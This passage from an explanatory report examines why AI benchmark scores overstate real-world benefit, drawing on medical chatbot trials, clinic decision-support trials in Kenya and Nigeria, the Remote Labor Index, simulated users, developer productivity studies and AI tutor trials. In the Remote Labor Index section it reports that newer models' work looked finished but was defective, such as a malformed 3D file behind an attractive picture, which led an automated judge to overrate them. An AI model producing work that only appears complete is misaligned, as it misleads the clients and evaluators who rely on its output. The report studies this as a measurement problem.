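Only the academics found a clear improvement. The on-site physicians found slightly fewer missing drugs and missing instructions (2 to 3 points each) but more useless tests. The laboratory results were also mixed. With AI feedback, the health workers removed from their plans about 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection. Only one of each would have been positive.

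The 59 patients weren't typical, because Abaluck and colleagues picked cases where the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans. This explains at least part of why the on-site physicians found errors in 93% of these plans and the academics in only 63%. With so few patients, the difference between −15.8 and −3.6 points could also be due to chance. The two groups differed more clearly when they compared the plans directly. The academics judged the AI-assisted plan less harmful in 38% of cases and the unassisted plan less harmful in 13%, while the on-site physicians slightly favored the unassisted plan, by 41% to 34%.

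### What notes leave out

A reviewer who sees only a health worker's notes can check whether a plan follows from them, but not whether they are complete. Suppose two women come in with stomach pain and the health worker writes the same note for both. One also has pain when urinating, but the health worker didn't ask about it. The reviewer has to give both plans the same mark, though one misses an infection.

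The language model also sees only the note. Its feedback can make the plan fit the note better, which is what a reviewer of notes can measure, so the marks can go up even if the plan is no better for the patient. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had put this kind of AI support into working clinics, and both measured quality by reviewing records afterwards.

The academics in Kano had more information than this example suggests, because they could also read the on-site physician's notes and all the test results. They were missing whatever neither clinician had written down, such as whether a patient seemed likely to keep taking new tablets. On a manual check, most of the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI feedback led health workers to do more about it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site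 physicians did. We can't tell from the study which group was right. The on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patients that the extra treatment wouldn't help much, but the academics had more training, so they may have been better judges of the long-term risk.

Incomplete notes also explain only part of the AI's weak results. Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests improved. Suggestions that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its advice on prescriptions hardly changed. Even with the physician's description, the model made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

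The on-site physicians are also an imperfect standard, since they failed to order tests for most of the cases of anaemia and urinary infection that the researchers found. Because the physicians treated everyone, nobody knows which plan would have left patients healthier. All four standards are proxies for patients' health, although an examination and a blood test are closer to it than a reading of the notes. A typical study would have reported the result from academics marking notes, which was the most favourable of the four.

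### Paid freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to include the paying client's judgement of the work. Its 240 projects range from animated advertisements to floor plans and data analysis, and freelancers had already done nearly all of them. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

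There is no answer key, so three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The AI's *automation rate* is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

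Manus, the best of six agents, had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Part of the rise came from better tools, including a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision, a chance METR's agents didn't have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported the latest result in November, 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

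Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both products and decided whether a client would accept the AI's product. The center tuned the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
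| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models agreed well with the human one (a correlation of 0.90), but it exaggerated the improvement over the earlier models three- to fivefold, apparently because newer models are better at producing work that looks finished. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still bad at operating such software. In the earlier equation, this is a way of raising the proxy for which b is close to zero. A judge that was accurate on last year's models can therefore be badly wrong on this year's, and the error is largest when a developer most wants to know how much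 has changed.

### What the index still misses

The Remote Labor Index uses evaluators in place of real clients. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each project and didn't need to use the work, for example to build a house from a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is less reassuring when almost all the work is unacceptable, because two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets harder to judge.

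The briefs are probably more complete than real ones, because the professionals who had done the work supplied them and the researchers followed up where something was missing. In ordinary freelance work, finding out what the client wants is part of the job, and an agent that never asks would miss whatever the brief leaves out. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear. It covers 23 of the 64 types of work on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

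*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports their caution. Hong gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

The automation rate also counts every project equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. And the rate leaves out the cost of finding the failures. Suppose that a client tries the AI first and hires a professional only if the result is unacceptable. If the AI succeeds with probability s and the professional charges H, this saves money only when

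cost of the AI's attempt + cost of checking it < s × H

For a $200 project with a success rate of 41.3%, the attempt and the check together have to cost less than about $83. At a success rate of 15.8%, the limit would be about $32. The calculation also holds only if the client can tell good work from bad, which is harder without the professional's skills.

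## Users between the system and the result

A person who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to describe the problem, and the chatbot receives only what they type. They then have to judge an answer that they couldn't have worked out themselves. A benchmark that supplies a complete case and scores the reply tests neither step.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Members of the control group could use whatever they normally used at home, and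 most turned to search engines and health websites. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was relevant.

| Task | Models alone | People using a model | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Choose the best course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference |

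The 47% figure comes from heise online's news report *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Bean and colleagues summarise both results as no better than the control group's, which understates the first result, because the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The gap on the course of action is only about 12 points, although this decision matters more for a patient's safety. The chatbot made no measurable difference to what people decided to do, but without a control group, a deployer might have thought it was still worth having despite the 12-point loss.

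### From a headache to a decision

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache. The cause is bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency care. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but the missing detail may explain the difference just as well, because sudden onset is an important sign of a bleed.

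Such omissions were common. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Another participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Real patients also leave out information, according to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions in large collections of chatbot conversations. Its examples of risky behaviour also include leading questions, which can prompt a chatbot to agree with the user. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what benchmarks miss when they start from a case that someone has already organised.

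A system can recover some of this information by asking for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of an agent built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. For 517 people who had also reported a diagnosis from a clinician, doctors checked whether that diagnosis was among the agent's top five. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between agents that chose their own questions (72%) and those that followed a standard medical interview (78%).

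These participants had real symptoms, which makes the study more realistic than one with written scenarios. But the accuracy figures depend on participants' reports of what a clinician had told them. The figures also measure only the agent's list of possible diagnoses, and a person who receives five of them still has to decide what to do.

Participants in Bean and colleagues' study were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, whereas choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants did notice mistakes and redirect the conversation, including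 one whose model had at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

Finally, users must decide whether to act on the advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. The sample is small and the answers rely on memory, but the survey suggests that deployers can't assume users will either follow a chatbot's advice or check it. Even trained clinicians sometimes ignore correct advice. Following chatbots more often would also have limited benefit, since the models alone chose the best course of action in only 56.3% of cases.

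### Dividing up the gap

Raman and colleagues used this trial to estimate what a better benchmark could achieve. They distinguish two kinds of assumption behind a benchmark score. A *task assumption* is about the conversation, for example that users write like doctors. Researchers can test it by comparing benchmark conversations with real ones. An *outcome assumption* is about what happens afterwards, for example that users accept the model's answer. Testing it requires data on what people do or on their health afterwards.

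They write the deployment gap as a sum with one term Γ for each assumption a:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

They then drop the assumptions one at a time and record how far accuracy at naming a condition falls.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change (points) | Assumption dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full case in a doctor's words | 95% | | |
| One message in a patient's words | 83% | −12 | Task: who writes the query |
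| Conversation over several turns | 64% | −19 | Task: a single message |
| Answer given by a real user | 34% | −30 | Outcome: the model decides |

The task assumptions account for 31 of the 61 points, so Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap. These benchmarks would do so by giving lower, more accurate scores, which would leave users no better off.

The size of each term depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had first let a conversation run over several turns while keeping the doctor's complete description. Accuracy might have fallen only from 95% to 92%, because the first message would already have contained everything the model needed. Switching to patients' wording would then have lowered it to 64%. The number of turns would account for 3 points instead of 19, and the wording for 28 instead of 12, but the total for the two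 task assumptions would still be 31.

That total also changes if the user's decision comes first. In the table, accuracy with real users is 53% of accuracy in the previous step (34 ÷ 64). If users would lose the same proportion of correct answers after any conversation, dropping the outcome assumption first would reduce accuracy from 95% to about 50%. The user's decision would then account for 45 points of the loss and the conversation for 16. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and intend the figures as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first.

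The same calculation shows how much improving each part might help. If the model always received a complete description, people using it would name a relevant condition about 50% of the time instead of 34%. If the conversations stayed as they were but people always picked out the right answer, they would name one 64% of the time. These figures are illustrations, because a better conversation would probably also change how people treat the answer.

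The last 30 points are the difference between 64% and the trial result, so they also include any mistakes in scoring participants' answers. They don't include the gap between naming a condition and recovering from it, because nobody in the trial was ill.

### Could a better benchmark close half the gap?

The trial's transcripts provide a rough check. In the real conversations, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. By this measure, about 26 points were lost before or during the conversation and at least 34 afterwards. Each rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the two losses could be equal.

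A benchmark may be able to measure more than the first half. A model that names one right condition and two wrong ones counts as a success in these figures, but users who can't tell them apart will often choose badly. A stricter scoring rule could penalise such answers, for example by counting only the model's strongest recommendation, and might then capture part of the last 30 points.

The first half is harder to measure in advance than the decomposition suggests. The messages came from people in the trial, and most of what someone writes after the first message is a reply to a particular model, so a developer with a new model can reuse only the opening messages. The 19-point loss from longer conversations is also unlikely to be constant. Additional turns helped in the study by Breda and colleagues, probably because the agent was asking the questions.

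Even a realistic conversation test may not predict which model will serve users best:

| Model | Alone | Relevant condition named in conversation | Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |

Command R+ did best in conversation, but its users gave the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error overlap, so this could be chance. Still, a buyer who chose among these models by their conversation scores would have had no good reason to expect the best results with users.

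"About half" is therefore a fair description of this trial, though Raman and colleagues say the numbers may not generalise. Their stronger and more important point is that no score based on conversations alone can show what people will do next. They propose that developers document their assumptions about this and test them in stages.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Long before chatbots, the people using medical AI and the places where they used it affected its results. In earlier tests, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had come close to specialists' accuracy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examines what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics began to use it.

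In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor in quality to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms they couldn't make dark enough. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to see a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened in a day from about 200 to 100.

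An accuracy figure for gradable photographs leaves all of this out. If the system rejects 21% of images, even perfect accuracy on the rest gives a correct result for only 79% of the total. In Raman and colleagues' terms, the lighting problem violates a task assumption, and Google could have found it by collecting photographs from the clinics beforehand. Whether patients make the journey after a referral is an outcome question. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried that the journey would be a hardship.

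### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in total.

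The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best course of action or none did.

The simulation might still have been useful if it had shown which scenarios real users would do badly on. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to real users' average scores against simulated users' average scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that real users did 10 points better wherever simulated users did 10 points better. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, and a slope as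 high as 0.5 is possible in some cases, but none of the results is compatible with 1.

Simulated users also differ from real ones outside medical scenarios. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used with a simulated airline customer. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents also succeeded more often with the simulators. High scores on such benchmarks may therefore be partly because simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones.

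Better simulators can reduce the problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated users and environments, cites research in which assistants did substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations than with ordinary ones. The survey also cites evidence that simulators imitate some demographic groups and dialects better than others. A developer who relied on them could miss a failure that mainly affects people the simulator imitates badly.

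*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) questions whether the bias in simulated users cancels out when researchers compare two versions of a system. When researchers change one feature of a simulated experiment, the language model may also change other things about the user it is playing. The difference in results then can't be attributed only to the feature they meant to test.

Simulators remain useful for finding faults cheaply, since an assistant that fails with a patient, cooperative user will probably fail with many real ones.

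### Newer models and real patients

The trial by Bean and colleagues is itself a controlled study, in which participants received £2.25 to act out written scenarios. Real patients can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover and have more reason to keep asking their own, but they may also be too frightened to think clearly. The study can't show whether they would do better or worse than its participants.

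The study's models were also old by the time *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2026, because the researchers had collected their data between August and October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit.

No full replication with a current model seems to have appeared yet. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers presented 17 scenarios both as exam-style questions and as patient-style messages, and the measured failure rate depended on the format as well as the model. But the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the experiment didn't test how real users would describe their symptoms or respond to the advice.

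*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) studies real users' health conversations from four countries, without random assignment. A language model scored each conversation for risk. Among the 14,420 conversations that involved only one major model, the share rated high-risk rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This gives deployers reason to doubt that a newer model is automatically safer in use. It doesn't prove that the advice got worse, because people may have brought riskier questions to newer versions, and nobody knows what happened to their health.

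Two registered trials could provide better evidence. One, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. According to AI Analytics' copy of the registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. Its results don't seem to have been published.

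The other trial, at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, responds directly to the failures that Bean and colleagues found. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a planned enrolment of 220 people and a completion date of July 2027. One group uses standard GPT-4o. The other uses a version that must ask clarifying questions before presenting the possible conditions, their approximate likelihood and a recommended course of action in a fixed format. Because both groups use the same model, a difference between them would show how much the design of the conversation matters. It wouldn't show whether the questions or the structured answer helped, since the new version changes both.

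## Randomised trials of AI in ordinary use

Researchers can measure how an AI tool affects people's health, learning or work by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their results with those of people who didn't get it. Few have done this on a large scale. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found 8,532 AI studies in the main US trial registry. Only 30.5% were randomised, and the median enrolment was 193.

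Two much larger studies took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, advises the officer, who makes every decision. At key points in the visit, it sends the officer's notes to a language model (GPT-4o in both studies). The model responds with a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

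### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analysed 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introduction, they found fewer errors of all four kinds in the tool group:

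| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

Like the academic physicians in the Nigerian clinic study, these raters saw only written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where it is hardest to tell whether clinicians examined patients better or just wrote fuller notes.

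Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Designing the trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second team's trial of the same tool, with an outcome closer to patients' health. The trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

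In the trial of AI Consult at Penda, clinicians in the control group used the same electronic records with the tool switched off, and could look things up wherever they normally did. The trial therefore measured what the tool added to Penda's usual care, which already included regular audits and feedback. A clinic with weaker routines might gain more from the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians rather than their patients, assigning 52 to the tool and 51 to usual care. Randomising patients would have given the most information for a trial of this size, but each clinician would then have had the tool for some patients and not for others. Advice about one child's fever could easily affect how the clinician treats the next child.

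This reduces but doesn't eliminate *contamination*, in which people in the control group get some of the treatment. Colleagues in the same clinic talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians had probably just spent eleven weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned from it, as the share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Contamination usually makes a helpful tool look less helpful than it is.

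Agweyu and colleagues chose treatment failure within 14 days as the outcome, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group the patient's clinician was in.

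Finally, they analysed patients in the groups they were assigned to (intention to treat), even if the clinician ignored every alert. Leaving participants out can bias the results. In *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a trial of an AI maths tutor in Tennessee, pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores had improved enough. Dropping them from the analysis would have removed many of the pupils the programme had helped most, so Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone who had started.

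The Kenyan trial departed from this principle in small ways. It left out 306 visits in which patients saw clinicians from both groups, and 254 in which they saw several clinicians from the same group. Of more than 9,000 patients, it also lost track of 61 in the tool group and 29 in the control group. Because the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures, even a few among the missing patients could have shifted the result slightly.

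### The design effect

Randomising clinicians has a statistical cost. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because some clinicians are better than others or see sicker people. Ninety patients of one clinician therefore provide less information than ninety patients who each see a different one. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same result. With an average of m patients per clinician,

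design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. In the Kenyan trial, m was 9,347 ÷ 103, or about 91. With an assumed ICC of 0.01, the design effect is

1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9

so the 9,347 patients were worth about 4,900 independent ones. Even a tiny ICC matters when each clinician sees many patients. An analysis that ignored it would give confidence intervals about 27% too narrow.

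Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies an intracluster correlation of just under 0.006 and the equivalent of about 6,200 independent patients. Uneven caseloads would increase the design effect.

Randomising whole clinics would have reduced contamination further, but with a much greater loss of statistical power. With 16 clinics, m would have been 584 patients per clinic. At the same ICC, the design effect would have been 6.8, making the sample equivalent to about 1,400 individually randomised patients. The ICC might be lower for clinics than for clinicians, but with so few clinics the two groups could also have differed a lot by chance.

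### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But in the main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 control patients and 90 in the tool group, while Kawangware had 24 control patients and 329 in the tool group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with a larger share of its patients at those clinics will look worse.

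In an invented example, an AI tool cuts failures by a quarter in each of two clinics, but most of its users work in the clinic with the higher failure rate.

| Clinic | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| High risk | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |
| Both | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) |

The combined figures make the tool look harmful, although patients in each clinic do better with it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjustment corrects for it by, roughly, comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the comparisons. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so one busy clinician with unusual results can't dominate the total.

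The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. The support is weaker than that count suggests, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Korom and colleagues reduced the risk of such an imbalance by splitting the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight, but mention no split by clinic. With only about six clinicians per clinic, chance can easily produce large imbalances.

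### Why the result doesn't rule out a benefit

The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't show that the tool reduces failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. If that estimate were right and held across all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures annually at four US cents per patient.

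The trial was too small to confirm an effect of this size. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but an odds ratio of 0.77 would lower a 2% rate only to about 1.55%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 27,000 independent patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or roughly 50,000 with a design effect of 1.9. For deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer, simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients. The trial's results do, however, make a halving of treatment failure unlikely.

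The notes improved again. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for both. But the trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. A hospital that looked only at the notes would have expected a much larger benefit for patients than the trial found.

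One possible reason is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4%.

In the earlier study, from 2025, Penda worked hard to change such habits. Respected colleagues coached the clinicians, and each clinician learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, before the coaching, and 12.7% afterwards. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool under more ordinary conditions, with no added incentives to use it and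 clinicians free to ignore it. It would therefore score high for flexibility of adherence on PRECIS-2.

It is hard to say how much more patients would have benefited if clinicians had followed all the advice. Clinicians may have ignored it mainly where it made little difference, or the physicians may have overrated it because they were reading notes. In both studies, patients in the tool group did better by about five in 1,000, but the difference was not statistically significant in either. The studies share a tool, a network and many clinicians, so their agreement is suggestive but not independent confirmation. The tool probably has a small effect on patients or none.

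### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Penda could switch the tool off for the control group. Withholding tools is harder when people choose their own, as METR found when studying software developers.

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. According to Fortune, it involved 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to speed them up. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. This is efficient because it compares each developer's tasks with and without AI, which removes differences in skill between developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

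In August 2025 METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

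Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show a saving of 10%, which is correct for those tasks but far too low for the developer's work as a whole. This is a failure of external validity, and more careful randomisation would not fix it.

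A second problem affected internal validity. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finished would be unusually quick, and the study would underestimate the benefit of AI. Time was also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

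METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its own data are very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tries to fill in the tasks and developers missing from those data. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

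METR lists several other designs, each with drawbacks. It could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each works either with or without AI for the whole trial. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer keen AI users would sign up, and the trial would need more people. It could set the tasks itself, which would prevent developers from choosing them but make the work less like what they normally do. Or it could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. The last option seems the most promising, since people may accept a week without AI more readily than several months.

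Randomised trials are easier to run before a tool becomes popular. An organisation that introduces a tool in stages can choose at random who gets it first, as Penda did in 2025, and nobody has to give up something they already rely on.

### AI tutors in three places

Even a well-run field trial shows only what happened where it took place. Of three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, one found a large gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

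The large gain came from an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, which Google ran with partners among 1,763 pupils in 12 schools (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers randomised classrooms within each school. In about half of their maths lessons, teachers in the chosen classrooms used a version of Google's Gemini that guides pupils with questions and seldom gives answers. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classrooms.

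Ghahramani equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that these pupils normally gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a country where pupils normally learn faster, so the estimate in years generalises even less well than the estimate in standard deviations.

The trial that found a small gain was in Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low randomised whole grades within 18 middle schools over two school years. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions. In the treated grades, they spent these sessions practising on the learning website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

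The pupils hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised. Pupils used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers built their lessons around the tutor, and 69% of pupils met the target for using it.

Teacher leadership may not explain the difference between the two trials' results, because the trials differed in other ways too. The control classes in Sierra Leone had their normal lessons, while control pupils at 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools used other maths software at least some of the time, so the Tennessee trial measured the gain over a stronger alternative. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained most, whereas the Tennessee programme was for pupils who were behind. The transport formula therefore implies that a school that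 wants a tutor for struggling pupils should expect less than the average gain in Sierra Leone, even if it copies everything else.

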